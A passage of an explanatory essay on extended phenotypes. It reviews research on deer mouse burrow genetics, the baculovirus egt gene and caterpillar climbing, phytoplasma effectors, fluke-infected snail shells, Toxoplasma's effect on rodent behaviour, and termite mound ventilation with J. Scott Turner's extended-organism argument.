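| 20 | Entrance-tunnel length | 2.47 | 3.6% | About 3 cm longer |
| 5 | Presence of an escape tunnel | 3.38 | 6.2% | 30% more likely to dig one |

The three effects on length add up. Backcross mice with an oldfield copy in all three regions dug tunnels that were on average nearly as long as an oldfield mouse's, and mice with none dug tunnels like a deer mouse's. But the three regions together explain only about 15% of the variation in tunnel length. Mice with the same alleles in these regions dug very different tunnels, and the same mouse may dig differently from trial to trial. Weber and colleagues estimated that about 24% of the variation was genetic, so the three regions may account for more than half of the genetic part. That share could be too high, since studies of this size tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

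The escape-tunnel result is less simple than the 46% figure suggests. If one dominant allele fully controlled the trait, every carrier would dig an escape tunnel and no other mouse would. Weber and colleagues found a much smaller difference between carriers and other mice, and they offer two explanations. The region lies at the end of its linkage group, so the responsible mutation may be some way from the nearest marker, which would make its effect look weaker. Alternatively, other regions may also contribute, each with an effect too small for this experiment to detect.

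Ten years later, Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues reanalysed nearly all the same mice with about 100,000 markers in *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution* (2023), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. They measured total burrow length, not just the entrance tunnel, and again found three regions. Two matched the earlier ones on linkage groups 2 and 20, and the third was new. The region on linkage group 1 did not reappear, possibly because the measurement had changed, so it has the weakest support of the three earlier regions.

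### Inheritance or learning?

The mice in these experiments had grown up in cages and had never dug in sand before their first trial, so practice could not explain why the species differed. But they had grown up with parents of their own species. To test whether this affected their burrowing, Metz, Bedford and colleagues exchanged pups between the species one or two days after birth (*Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, 2017). They moved some pups alone into a litter of the other species and others with their whole litter.

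Being raised by the other species did not change the burrows that pups of either species dug. Eight of the 16 oldfield pups raised by deer mice dug escape tunnels, as did 22 of the 53 raised by their own parents. No fostered deer mouse dug one. Metz and colleagues tested each pup alone and only once, at between 19 and 31 days old, so it could not have learned from an earlier trial.

Fostering after birth cannot rule out an influence in the womb, as Metz and colleagues acknowledge. The hybrids largely remove this doubt, because they dug like oldfield mice even though their mothers were deer mice. Whatever made their burrows long must have come from their fathers, who contributed only sperm before birth.

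The same study found that oldfield mice dig complete burrows at a younger age than deer mice. One of five did so at 17 days, before the usual age of weaning, whereas no deer mouse did until day 27. Young oldfield mice are smaller than deer mice of the same age and ran less on an exercise wheel, so stronger or faster-growing bodies do not explain the difference.

Metz and colleagues then bred 60 backcross mice and tested each as a juvenile and as an adult. The region on linkage group 2 affected burrowing at both ages. Among mice with an oldfield copy there, 65% dug a burrow by 24 days, compared with 39% of the others. As adults, mice with the oldfield copy dug about 28 cm and the others about 22 cm. Either one gene has both effects or two neighbouring genes are inherited together.

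### Moving one region into the other species

A backcross mouse carries oldfield DNA in many places, so its burrow reflects their combined effects. To isolate a single region, Harringmeyer and colleagues focused on the one from linkage group 2 (chromosome 4 in their paper), which had the largest effect in their reanalysis. By backcrossing further and measuring burrows from 892 mice in all, they narrowed the region from about 30 million DNA letters to 12 million, less than 0.5% of the genome. Then, starting from new founders, they bred a line of mice with oldfield DNA in this region and deer mouse DNA almost everywhere else.

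Siblings in this line shared parents and cages but could have zero, one or two oldfield copies of the region. Burrows averaged 11.0 cm for mice with no copies, 13.6 cm for those with one and 13.3 cm for those with two. Having either one or two copies thus lengthened burrows by about a fifth, which fits the dominance in the original cross. The researchers tested the mice without knowing how many copies each had. This is much closer to a controlled experiment than the mapping was, because it varied only one small part of the genome.

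The extra 2.6 cm is still only about 8% of the difference between the species. In the same enclosures, deer mice averaged 8.6 cm and oldfield mice 40.0 cm.

To find out how the region lengthens a burrow, Harringmeyer and colleagues filmed mice digging into a sand-filled tube with a transparent side. Oldfield mice started sooner and dug for longer than deer mice. Kicks with both hind legs, which throw loose sand out behind the mouse, made up about 30% of digging movements in oldfield mice, compared with under 3% in deer mice. The chromosome 4 region affected the kicks, which made up 7.6% of movements in mice with an oldfield copy and 4.2% in their siblings without one. The region had no detectable effect on how soon the mice started or how long they dug.

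Metz and colleagues had suggested that the alleles behind early digging and long adult tunnels might work by increasing the drive to dig. The films suggest that, at least in adults, the alleles instead affect the choice of movement, though a test on 70 mice could have missed a small effect on drive.

How the DNA affects the burrow is still only partly understood. Harringmeyer and colleagues did not identify the gene responsible, and a stretch of twelve million letters can hold many genes. They think the nerve cells in the spinal cord that coordinate the legs are a likely place to look, because a hind kick moves both legs together, as a gallop does.

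*cis-Regulatory changes in locomotor genes are associated with the evolution of burrowing* (Hu, York and colleagues, 2022) compares gene activity in the brains of hybrids that had just spent 90 minutes digging with that in hybrids that had only a thin layer of sand. A hybrid's cells contain both species' alleles, so if one allele is more active than the other in the same cells, the cause must lie in the DNA near that gene. Digging changed the relative activity of the two alleles in 177 genes. Of these genes, 31 affect coordination of movement in laboratory mice, and in 26 of the 31, digging increased the activity of the oldfield allele more than that of the other allele.

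Markers near these movement genes were also more strongly associated with entrance-tunnel length in the 2013 cross than randomly chosen sets of markers were. The genes therefore probably include some that affect burrowing, but the study does not show that any particular one does. It also used whole-brain samples, which can hide what happens in a small set of cells.

### Does a longer burrow help a mouse survive?

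Deer mouse burrows clearly meet the first condition for an extended phenotype, that the structure varies with inherited differences, and the evidence for this is direct. Such evidence is missing for beaver dams. Laboratory crosses cannot show whether the differences also affect survival or reproduction. Longer burrows could have spread by chance, or because the alleles that produce them have another useful effect.

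There are good reasons to suspect a benefit. Bedford, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Interspecific variation in cooperative burrowing behavior by Peromyscus mice* that oldfield mice nest almost exclusively in burrows they dig, while deer mice have other refuges. Open fields offer little cover from predators or extreme temperatures, and a deep nest could protect against both. Mice also use the escape tunnel to flee. When Weber and colleagues dug towards a nest in the wild, the mouse usually left through it. That is evidence of how mice use the tunnel, but it doesn't show how often a wild mouse needs it or how many more young a mouse with a tunnel raises.

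Weber and colleagues also point out that the oldfield allele increased the feature in all four regions, as expected if selection had favoured bigger burrows. If each region were equally likely to work in either direction, all four would increase it by chance one time in sixteen. The evidence is weaker still because the researchers chose the oldfield mouse for its long burrows, which made it more likely to carry alleles that lengthen them.

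*Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation*, written in 2015 by two members of the laboratory behind most of these experiments, listed measuring the adaptive value of burrowing in the wild among the next steps. Seven years later, Hu and colleagues still described protection from a fluctuating environment as one explanation for the long burrows. Metz and colleagues support the claim that burrow differences can affect fitness by citing a study of southern African whistling rats and a general book on animal architecture. The line bred by Harringmeyer and colleagues could help test whether they do. Researchers could keep siblings that differ in one genomic region in outdoor enclosures with natural predators and count the survivors.

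Even a difference in survival would not show which trait selection had favoured, because the chromosome 4 region affects both early digging and adult burrow length. If young mice in open fields survive better when they can dig at three weeks old, an allele for early digging would spread, and the longer adult burrow could be a by-product. Equally, selection could have favoured the longer burrow, with early digging as the by-product. Metz and colleagues say that their results make it difficult to identify the targets of selection, "if any". To show that burrow length matters, an experiment would have to vary the burrows themselves, for instance by giving mice ready-made ones of different lengths.

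How much a burrow helps its digger's alleles also depends on who uses it. In *Automated tracking reveals the social network of beach mice and their burrows*, Bedford, Gable and colleagues tracked wild oldfield mice on the coast and found that each adult regularly used several burrows, often at the same time as its relatives. They suggest that mice that build and maintain several burrows may gain inclusive fitness when relatives use them. As with a dam that outlives its builder, sheltering unrelated visitors would not help the digger's alleles.

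## Parasites that change their hosts' behaviour and bodies

In the deer mouse experiments, researchers traced part of a burrow's length to a stretch of twelve million DNA letters, but not to a single gene. A virus has so few genes that researchers can disable one, put it back and compare animals infected with each version. They have done this with one group of insect viruses, measuring the height at which infected caterpillars die.

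### A virus gene and a caterpillar that stays in the tree

The spongy moth (*Lymantria dispar*, formerly called the gypsy moth) is a forest pest whose caterpillars eat leaves at night. By day, healthy caterpillars hide in bark crevices or climb down to the soil, where birds are less likely to find them. Those infected with a baculovirus, one of a family of DNA viruses that attack insects, climb to the top of the tree and die there. Their bodies liquefy, and rain helps spread millions of virus particles over the leaves below, which other caterpillars eat. German speakers have called the condition *Wipfelkrankheit*, or tree-top disease, since the nineteenth century.

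The climb happens quickly, late in the infection. *Phototransduction and circadian entrainment are the key pathways in the signaling mechanism*, a 2018 study, tracked infected spongy moth caterpillars in a tall column. Their mean height rose from 17.5 cm six days after infection to 34.6 cm twelve hours later, by which time about two thirds of them were dead.

In *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, Hoover, Grove and colleagues (2011) suspected a virus gene called *egt*. A caterpillar has to shed its skin several times as it grows, and the hormone 20-hydroxyecdysone triggers each moult. The *egt* gene encodes an enzyme that inactivates this hormone by attaching a sugar to it, so the infected caterpillar stops moulting and goes on eating.

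The researchers compared six versions of the virus. Two were natural strains with a working *egt*. In two more, an unrelated gene interrupted *egt*, so the virus could not make the enzyme. For the last two, they removed one of these interruptions and restored the original gene. The researchers infected caterpillars that had just moulted into their fourth stage, and injected others with virus-free fluid. Each caterpillar then lived alone in a tall plastic bottle with food at the bottom and a screen to climb on.

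Caterpillars infected with either natural strain died high in the bottle, while those infected with a virus that lacked a working *egt* died at the bottom. When the gene was restored, caterpillars died high in the bottle again. Accidental damage to other parts of the virus during genetic engineering therefore can't explain the deaths at the bottom, because restoring *egt* would not have repaired it.

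All the infected caterpillars behaved alike in the early and middle stages of the disease. Near the end, those without the viral enzyme went back down, while the others stayed up until they died. The experiment therefore shows that *egt* affects where a dying caterpillar ends up, but not that the gene makes it climb.

### What else the gene does

A virus gains from blocking the moult no matter where its host dies. In Penn State's article *Gypsy moth caterpillars hormonal slaves to virus gene*, Hoover says that a caterpillar preparing to moult may go 24 hours without feeding, during which it adds no tissue for the virus to use. According to *Baculoviruses*, a 2013 overview, one milligram of caterpillar can yield more than 10 million of the protein packets in which the virus travels. At that rate, ten extra milligrams of growth would yield more than 100 million additional packets.

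The enzyme also gives the virus more time before its host dies. In *Deletion of the Lymantria dispar multicapsid nucleopolyhedrovirus ecdysteroid UDP-glucosyl transferase gene*, Slavicek, Popham and Riegel (1999) removed the enzyme to make a pesticide that would kill spongy moths faster. The altered virus did kill faster in the last caterpillar stage. Hoover and colleagues used a virus from this project as one of their two disrupted strains.

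So *egt* would probably spread even if every infected caterpillar died on the ground. Dying high up could be a further benefit that selection has favoured, or it could be a by-product of blocking the moult. For example, Hoover and colleagues mention that low hormone levels might keep an infected caterpillar in better condition for longer, so that it can still look for leaves late in the disease.

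The Penn State article gives two more possible explanations. Without the signal to moult, the caterpillars may constantly want to eat and so stay among the leaves. In the bottles, though, the food was at the bottom, so hunger could explain the result only if it makes caterpillars climb wherever the food is. Michael Grove, who began the study, thought the caterpillars might climb to moult and then get stuck at the top.

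Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015), in *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, suggest nearly the opposite. They point out that spongy moth caterpillars feed high in the tree and move down to moult. A virus with *egt* suppresses the moult and so the descent, whereas a caterpillar infected with a virus whose *egt* is disrupted goes down to moult and dies there. This fits the bottle experiment better than Grove's idea, since the caterpillars whose virus lacked the enzyme went down at the end. If this is right, *egt* keeps caterpillars up the tree by removing a reason to leave it, rather than by making them climb.

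### Other caterpillars, other results

Han and colleagues worked with the beet armyworm, a moth whose caterpillars have their own baculovirus. They made one virus that lacked most of *egt* and another that lacked only the short sequence where protein production starts. The second virus still copied the gene into RNA, the intermediate between gene and protein, but could not make the enzyme. Caterpillars infected with either virus died low down, so the enzyme itself is needed for them to die higher up.

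The timing suggests that *egt* here keeps the caterpillar alive until something else makes it climb. In the first set of trials, caterpillars infected with a normal virus stayed low until about 52 hours after infection, then climbed. Those whose virus lacked the gene began dying at 43 hours, and nearly all were dead before 52. In a separate survival test, caterpillars died after an average of about 74 hours with a natural strain and 65 without the gene. Han and colleagues think other virus genes are probably involved in the climbing.

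Light is part of the mechanism. An earlier study from the same laboratory found that infected armyworms died at the top of a jar when lit from above and at the bottom when lit from below. Song, Wei and Wang (2025), in *Fungal Pathogen Infection by Metarhizium anisopliae Alters Climbing Behavior of Lymantria dispar*, add that the light has to reach the armyworm between 43 and 50 hours after infection. They also say the mechanism of tree-top disease is not fully understood.

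In some other species, the gene does not seem to matter. *Baculovirus-induced tree-top disease* (Ros, van Houte and colleagues, 2014) examined a different baculovirus, which infects both beet armyworms and cabbage loopers. Deleting its *egt* did not change where either kind of caterpillar died. *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori* reports that deletion does not alter behaviour in infected silkworms either. But in the cotton bollworm, silencing *egt* reduced climbing in an experiment described in a review, *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts* (Masoudi, Joseph and Keyhani, 2024).

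| Caterpillar | Virus | Result of deleting or silencing *egt* | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spongy moth | Its own | Dies at the bottom | Hoover and colleagues |
| Beet armyworm | Its own | Dies low, before climbing would begin | Han and colleagues |
| Cotton bollworm | Its own | Climbs less | Masoudi and colleagues |
| Beet armyworm | One that infects several species | No change in where it dies | Ros and colleagues |
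| Cabbage looper | The same one | No change in where it dies | Ros and colleagues |
| Silkworm | Its own | No change in behaviour | *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori* |

The beet armyworm appears twice with different results, so the caterpillar's biology alone cannot explain the pattern. Ros and colleagues conclude that *egt* is not a "gene for an extended phenotype" in baculoviruses generally. They suspect that in some species, including the spongy moth, it affects climbing only through behaviour connected with moulting. The cotton bollworm may be an exception. Song and colleagues describe work in that species in which juvenile hormone promotes climbing and the moulting hormone counteracts it, so an enzyme that removes the moulting hormone would favour climbing.

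On Shalizi's statistical definition, *egt* is still a gene "for" dying high in the spongy moth, even if it works entirely by stopping a moult. But the variation in results weakens the claim that *egt* evolved for this purpose. Masoudi and colleagues report that nearly all baculoviruses of moths and butterflies have the gene, including those in which it doesn't affect where the caterpillar dies. In all these viruses, the gene encodes an enzyme that inactivates the moulting hormone, so inactivating the hormone is more likely to be its original function.

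A second baculovirus gene, *ptp*, raises the same problem. It makes infected silkworms crawl about restlessly, which could carry the virus to new leaves. *The Baculovirus Uses a Captured Host Phosphatase to Induce Enhanced Locomotory Activity* (2012) found that this effect apparently does not depend on the protein's enzyme activity, which had seemed likely to alter the host's nerve signals. The protein is also part of the virus particle, and without it the virus infects less well and its genes are much less active in several tissues, especially the brain. The crawling may therefore just result from a thorough infection of the brain, and selection would favour thorough infection even if crawling did not help the virus spread.

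The bottle experiment did not test whether dying high up spreads more virus. It plausibly does, because particles released at the top of a tree can reach many leaves, but Masoudi and colleagues still write that climbing "presumably" helps the virus to disperse. Who benefits also depends on how many strains infect one caterpillar. If a strain without *egt* shares a host with a strain that has it, both benefit from the same enzyme. The gene gains an advantage over its rivals only to the extent that those rivals are in other caterpillars.

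### Bacteria that turn flowers into leaves

Phytoplasmas are bacteria that live in the sugar-carrying vessels of plants. Leafhoppers, small sap-sucking insects, take them in from one plant and inject them into another. In between, the bacteria multiply in the insect's gut and reach its salivary glands. An infected plant may sprout dense bunches of thin shoots, known as witches' broom, or grow leaf-like structures in place of flowers.

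Nobody has managed to grow phytoplasmas in laboratory culture, so researchers cannot easily delete a gene as they did with the baculovirus. Instead, they put one bacterial gene into a healthy plant, usually the small weed *Arabidopsis*. If the plant develops a symptom, the protein that gene encodes is enough to cause it. *Extended phenotype of phytoplasmas in eukaryotic systems* describes several such proteins, called effectors, from the bacterium that causes aster yellows. The bacterium's genome encodes 56 candidate effectors.

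One of them, SAP54, causes the leafy flowers. Regulatory proteins in the plant switch on the genes that build petals and other floral parts. SAP54 binds to these regulators and to RAD23, a plant protein that delivers worn-out proteins to the cell's machinery for breaking them down. This machinery then destroys the regulators, and the flower develops as leaves. Infection does not turn flowers into leaves in mutant plants that lack the necessary RAD23 proteins, which is good evidence for this sequence of steps.

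SAP54 also attracts leafhoppers, which prefer to reproduce on plants that make the protein. Plants without SAP54 that had leafy flowers because of mutations in their own flower regulators did not attract them. Zigmunds Orlovskis and Saskia Hogenhout therefore concluded in 2016 that the attraction does not depend on the changes in development. The most conspicuous symptom of the disease may thus be a by-product of an effector that spread because it attracts insects, though leafy flowers could help the bacterium in some other way, for instance by giving it more green tissue to live in.

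Later experiments showed that female leafhoppers preferred plants with SAP54 only if males were already on them. SAP54 causes the breakdown of another regulator, SVP, which weakens the plant's response to the males. Mutant plants without SVP attracted females in the same way once males were present, even though the plants had no SAP54.

Another effector, SAP11, causes witches' broom by disrupting proteins that control growth. The same disruption reduces the plant's production of jasmonic acid, a hormone it uses against insects, so leafhoppers survive better on the plant and have more young. Unlike the leafy flowers, the branching comes from the same molecular step as the weaker defence, so removing SAP11 entirely could not show which of the two effects selection had favoured.

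The maize leafhopper normally cannot live on plants other than maize, yet it survived and reproduced on several other species when they had aster yellows. It failed to pick up the bacteria and pass them on, so the benefit to this insect does nothing for the bacterium. That benefit is a clear by-product of the same changes in the plant that help the leafhoppers that do carry the bacterium.

The effectors are strong candidates for extended phenotypes because they make plants better for the insects that spread the bacterium. But most of the evidence comes from laboratory plants, and having more leafhoppers on an infected plant helps the bacterium only if some of them later feed on healthy plants.

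### Damage, defence or manipulation?

Sick animals behave differently from healthy ones, and we can usually explain the difference without invoking a parasite gene. A fish with worms in its eyes, for example, may swim near the surface because it sees badly. Birds may then catch it more often, which benefits the worms if they need a bird as their next host. But that benefit need not be the reason why the worms live in the eyes or why the fish swims near the surface.

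A change in an infected host's behaviour can also be the host's own defence. In the early 1990s, Christine Müller and Paul Schmid-Hempel studied bumblebee workers that carried the larva of a parasitic fly. These bees often spent the night outside instead of in their warm nest. The cold slows the larva's growth and lets the bee live longer. Müller then found that bees with the same parasite tend to bury themselves in soil shortly before they die, and the fly develops better there over the winter. The first change seems to benefit the bee and the second the fly, so we have to ask separately for each change whether the parasite is manipulating its host.

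In a 1995 review, the parasitologist Robert Poulin proposed four criteria for judging whether a change in a host is an adaptation. The change is more likely to be one if it is complex, because damage seldom produces elaborate, well-ordered behaviour. It should also closely fit its supposed purpose, for example by bringing the host to the right place at the right time. Similar changes in unrelated parasites or hosts are further evidence of adaptation, since accidents are unlikely to recur in the same form. Finally, the change has to increase the fitness of the parasite or the host. Poulin thought that few of the examples published by then met this standard.

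Poulin and Dawkins both include fitness in their criteria. Dawkins also requires inherited variation in the parasite, which the *egt* experiment supplied. Poulin instead requires the change to be complex, whereas Dawkins would accept a slightly darker caddis case. Poulin accepts a benefit to either the host or the parasite, so anyone who wants to credit the parasite's genes must still show that the parasite benefits.

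Tree-top disease fits the third criterion well. Masoudi and colleagues describe climbing before death in ants, flies and grasshoppers infected with fungi, and in ants infected with the lancet fluke, a flatworm that has to get into a grazing mammal. Viruses, fungi and flatworms have no recent common ancestor from which they could have inherited this ability. But insects share much of their physiology, and if sick insects tend to climb anyway, many parasites could trigger climbing without having evolved to do so. Masoudi and colleagues also mention a fungus, *Metarhizium rileyi*, that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone with its own enzyme. Its hosts do not seem to climb, so losing the hormone is not enough by itself to cause climbing.

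### The snail's thick shell

Flukes are parasitic flatworms, and most spend part of their lives in a snail. A single larva enters the snail and multiplies asexually, and its descendants leave in large numbers to find the next host. Many flukes also castrate the snail, so the food that would have gone into making eggs goes to the parasite.

In *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins discussed reports that some snails infected with flukes have thicker shells than healthy snails. He asked why, if the extra thickness is the snail's own defence, healthy snails do not have it too. He answered that making a shell uses material that could otherwise go into eggs. Snail genes therefore do best with a compromise between protection and reproduction, while fluke genes benefit from the snail's survival but hardly at all from its eggs.

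Some invented numbers make the conflict concrete. Suppose that snails can build three kinds of shell:

| Shell | Chance of surviving the season | Eggs if the snail survives | Expected eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| Medium | 70% | 160 | 112 |
| Thick | 80% | 120 | 96 |

Selection on snail alleles favours a shell of medium thickness, which gives the most expected eggs. A fluke that releases larvae for as long as its snail lives does best in a snail with a thicker, safer shell. The flukes in a snail often descend from one larva, so the benefit of a safer snail would go largely to copies of the fluke alleles that caused it. Flukes need young snails to infect, but every fluke in the pond can use them, so a fluke allele that spared its host's eggs would gain no advantage over its rivals. The thickness of an infected snail's shell could then depend on the alleles of both species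 and belong to the phenotype of both.

Castration complicates this argument. If a snail will never lay another egg, a thicker shell can't reduce its reproduction. Selection on fluke genes and snail genes favours different shell thicknesses only while the snail can still breed or if it may recover. If recovery is possible, a snail allele that thickened the shell during infection might also spread, because it could help the snail outlive its flukes and breed again.

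Snails respond to flukes in ways that help themselves. In 1981 Dennis Minchella and Philip LoVerde reported that snails exposed to a blood fluke laid more eggs than usual early on, before an infection could castrate them. This increase is hard to explain as manipulation by the fluke, since a castrating parasite has little use for its host's eggs.

The thick shell may also be a by-product of castration. If the fluke stops the snail producing eggs and does not use all the resources this frees, the rest could go into the shell even if no gene in either animal was selected for thickening it. A researcher could test this by sterilising uninfected snails in some other way. If their shells thickened just as much, a fluke gene for castration would be enough to explain the effect, without a separate gene for shell thickness.

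The case is weak by Poulin's criteria. A thicker shell is a simple change, and whether it fits a purpose depends on what kills snails in a particular pond, since a shell that keeps out a crab is little use against drought. The evidence across species is also mixed, at least for growth, which biologists have studied more than thickness. Infected snails grow unusually large in some species and stay small in others. Nobody appears to have shown that flukes in thick-shelled snails leave more descendants, or to have found a fluke gene that affects the shell. Dawkins's argument explains how such a gene would benefit and remains the clearest account of how two genomes could share one trait, but it does not show that the gene exists.

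### Toxoplasma and the smell of cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect almost any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in the gut of domestic and wild cats. Infected cats shed the parasite in their droppings. If a rat or mouse swallows it, long-lasting cysts form in the rodent's brain and muscles, and a cat that eats the rodent becomes infected. A parasite allele that made rodents easier for cats to catch would therefore have an advantage.

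Manuel Berdoy, Joanne Webster and David Macdonald tested for this in rats in a 2000 paper. They let each rat explore an outdoor pen at night. One corner smelled of the rat itself, one of cat urine and one of rabbit urine, and the fourth had only water. Rabbits do not eat rats, so the rabbit corner showed how rats respond to another mammal's smell in general. Uninfected rats avoided the cat corner, while infected rats avoided it less and some seemed to prefer it.

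At first the effect seemed specific to cat odour. In 2007 Ajai Vyas and colleagues reported that infected rats and mice lost their aversion to it, while their sense of smell, general anxiety and ability to learn new fears stayed normal. Such a selective change would meet Poulin's criterion of fit, because brain damage would probably reduce more than one kind of fear.

In 2020, Madlaina Boillat and colleagues found instead that infected mice were less anxious in general, explored more, and lost their fear of other predators as well as cats. These changes were stronger in mice with more cysts and more inflamed brains. Masoudi and colleagues accurately cite this study for the loss of fear of cats, but they leave out the finding that makes it important, which is that the effects were not limited to fear of cats.

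Whether the fear is specific affects how much the parasite can gain, as another invented example shows. Suppose that each month a mouse has a 2% risk of death from cats, 6% from owls, foxes and other predators, and 2% from everything else. If these risks stay constant, the chance that a cat eventually gets it is roughly the cat's share of the total:

| Effect of infection | Cats | Other predators | Other causes | Chance that a cat gets the mouse |
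|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 6% | 2% | 20% |
| Doubles the risk from cats only | 4% | 6% | 2% | 33% |
| Doubles the risk from all predators | 4% | 12% | 2% | 22% |

Losing only the fear of cats raises the parasite's chances of reaching a cat by two thirds. A general loss of fear raises them by only a tenth, because something other than a cat usually eats the bolder mouse. Selection could still favour that small gain, so the 2020 result does not rule out an adaptation, but it makes it easier to believe that the boldness is a by-product of inflammation in the infected brain.

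Wendy Ingram and colleagues also found evidence against the inflammation account in 2013. Mice they infected with a weakened strain remained unafraid of cat urine after the parasite and any continuing inflammation had become undetectable. The infection must have left some lasting change, but this could as easily be early damage as a product of selection. The study also found that all three main North American lineages of the parasite caused the loss of aversion. This is awkward for Dawkins's first question, because if every strain compared has the effect, there is no inherited difference to trace.

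Researchers have also tried deleting genes from *Toxoplasma*, the method that worked for *egt*. The parasite has genes for an enzyme that helps to make dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and these were an attractive explanation for the bolder behaviour. Cristina Afonso and colleagues deleted one of them and reported in 2017 that infected mice still took more risks. Other genes may be responsible, but no one has yet found a *Toxoplasma* gene that, like *egt* in the virus, stops the change in behaviour when it is removed and brings it back when it is restored.

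There is even less evidence from the wild. In a 2013 article subtitled "fact or fiction?", Amanda Worth and colleagues pointed out that nobody had shown that the altered behaviour leads cats to eat more infected rodents. They also stressed that the parasite has other ways to spread. It can pass from a mother to her young, and meat-eaters of almost any species can catch it from their prey, so it can still spread if a fox eats the rodent.

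The closest thing to a field test is a 2021 study of hyenas in Kenya. Eben Gering and colleagues reported that infected cubs came closer to lions than uninfected cubs did, and that lions caused a larger share of their deaths. Lions are cats, so the parasite could reproduce in them. The cubs were not infected at random, however, and bolder cubs may have been more likely to catch the parasite. Even if infection did make cubs bolder, a lion that kills a cub without eating it does not catch the parasite.

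## Termite mounds and the objection that the mound is part of an organism

If fluke genes thicken a snail's shell, they do so against the selection on the snail's own genes. The tall mounds that *Macrotermes* termites build may also depend on the genes of two species, but these two are partners. Workers bring dead grass and wood into a mostly underground nest and pile the barely digested material into spongy combs. A fungus called *Termitomyces* grows on the combs and breaks down the tough plant material, which the termites then eat.

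The mound above a termite nest is a tower of soil one to three metres high, full of connected tunnels many times wider than a termite. Few termites live in it. J. Scott Turner, an American physiologist, compares the mound to a lung. He argues that Dawkins was wrong to treat such a structure as an effect of genes, and that it is better understood as part of a living organism.

### How air moves through the mound

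The fungus uses most of the air that the nest needs. Turner (2004), in *Extended Phenotypes and Extended Organisms*, attributes about 85% of the colony's metabolism to the fungi. He reports that oxygen in the nest stays 1 to 2 kilopascals below the outside level, which is about 21 kilopascals at sea level. Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues (2025), in *Termite mound architecture and climate control*, cite measurements of 800 to 1,500 litres of carbon dioxide a day from large mounds of one African species, so the air in a nest without ventilation would soon become stale.

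The carbon dioxide has to travel from the nest to the mound's outer wall and then pass through it. The pores in the wall are too small for wind to blow through, but gas diffuses through them easily. Diffusion is much too slow to carry the gas from the nest to the wall. *Termite mounds harness diurnal temperature oscillations for ventilation* (King, Ocko and Mahadevan, 2017) estimates that gas would take about four days to diffuse two metres, so something must push the air through the tunnels.

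In 1961 Martin Lüscher proposed that heat from the colony makes the air in the mound rise. Turner thought wind drives the airflow. The ground slows the air next to it, so a taller mound reaches faster wind. In a 2004 conference abstract, *Extended physiology of an insect-built structure*, Turner described the mound as an organ of gas exchange that captures the wind's energy. Both theories relied on indirect evidence, such as temperatures and the spread of a tracer gas, because the airflow is slow and termites plaster any sensor with mud.

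King and colleagues built a sensor from three tiny beads in a row. A pulse of current warms the middle bead, and moving air carries more of the heat to one neighbour than to the other. The difference shows the air's direction and speed. They used the sensor for a few minutes at a time in 25 mounds of *Odontotermes obesus*, a related fungus-growing termite, near Bangalore. Air in the outer tunnels rose slowly by day and sank faster at night.

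The outer tunnels heat up and cool down faster than the thick core of the mound. During the day the warm air in them rises while cooler air sinks through the centre, and at night the circulation reverses. An abandoned mound showed the same pattern, so the colony's heat cannot be the main cause. Pointing a powerful fan at a mound did not produce gusts inside it.

Those mounds stood in a forest with little wind, so they were not a fair test of Turner's theory, which he had developed for *Macrotermes michaelseni*, a species of open African savanna. Ocko, King and colleagues, including Turner, measured that species' mounds in Namibia in *Solar-powered ventilation of African termite mounds* (2017). In 121 measurements from about 30 mounds, the airflow again followed the temperature difference between the edge and the centre (a correlation of 0.76). Brief fluctuations in the flow were weaker than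 the average flow 90% of the time, and large ones often occurred on still nights. Wind probably contributed at windy moments of the day, but it was not the main driver.

Ocko and colleagues took these measurements in April and May, when termites build less and the wall is less permeable. Wind may matter more when there are open tunnels to the outside. Even so, Karibi-Botoye and colleagues call solar-powered ventilation the most widely accepted explanation.

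The Namibian results also cast some doubt on Turner's oxygen figure. Carbon dioxide stayed close to 5% all day. Respiration produces roughly one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen it uses, so a level of 5% suggests an oxygen shortfall of 3 or 4 kilopascals rather than Turner's 1 or 2. Turner had found less carbon dioxide at other times of year, so each figure may be right for its season. If so, the colony does not hold its air at one level throughout the year.

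### Rebuilding when the air is wrong

About a cubic metre of soil erodes from a *Macrotermes* mound each year, and Turner describes how workers replace it with soil from deep underground. The mound therefore keeps its form while its material changes, much as a body does.

On his account, this construction work also regulates the air. When the nest is stale, workers build the mound higher, which improves ventilation and so removes the reason for building. When too much outside air gets in, they block tunnels and seal holes. According to *The architectural design of smart ventilation and drainage systems in termite nests*, termites also frequently open and close millimetre-sized holes in the outer wall in response to carbon dioxide in the nest and the breeze outside.

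King and colleagues observed that workers often covered a foreign object within ten minutes and kept building for hours, even after a brief intrusion. This shows that termites repair damage, but not that they respond to oxygen or carbon dioxide, because a hole also lets in light, dry air and a draught. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues describe building as a set of responses to local cues, such as chemical signals, the curve of a surface and the movement of other termites, and say that the exact behaviour is still under study.

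The airflow measurements in the Namibian mounds also showed that the air inside was well mixed and that the slow step was diffusion through the wall. Termites would therefore probably improve gas exchange more by making the wall thinner or more open than by building a taller mound to catch more wind. Air circulates in abandoned mounds too, so circulation alone is not a sign of regulation. Any regulation would lie in how living termites alter the mound when conditions change.

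### Turner's argument

Turner begins with biologists' idea of adaptation, in which natural selection improves the fit between a phenotype and its environment. If the phenotype includes the mound, it also includes much of the termite's environment, such as its air, its temperature and the walls it touches. Turner thinks Dawkins's view therefore leads to an organism that adapts to itself.

He next asks whose phenotype the mound is. Termites carry the soil, but the fungi use most of the air. A fungal allele that raised the fungus's metabolism would make the nest air stale sooner. If stale air sets off building, the allele would change the mound even though the fungus moves no soil. By the caddis argument, the mound would then be part of the fungus's phenotype as well as the termites'. Turner thinks it is a mistake to ask which genes the mound belongs to.

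He proposes instead that termites, fungi and mound form one extended organism. A part falls within its boundary if it helps regulate conditions inside, keeping them steady when conditions outside change. A mound can therefore be an organ even though it has no cells, and termites and fungi can belong to the same organism even though they share no recent ancestor. On his view, organisms adapt by regulating their surroundings, and genes are one of the things that help them do so.

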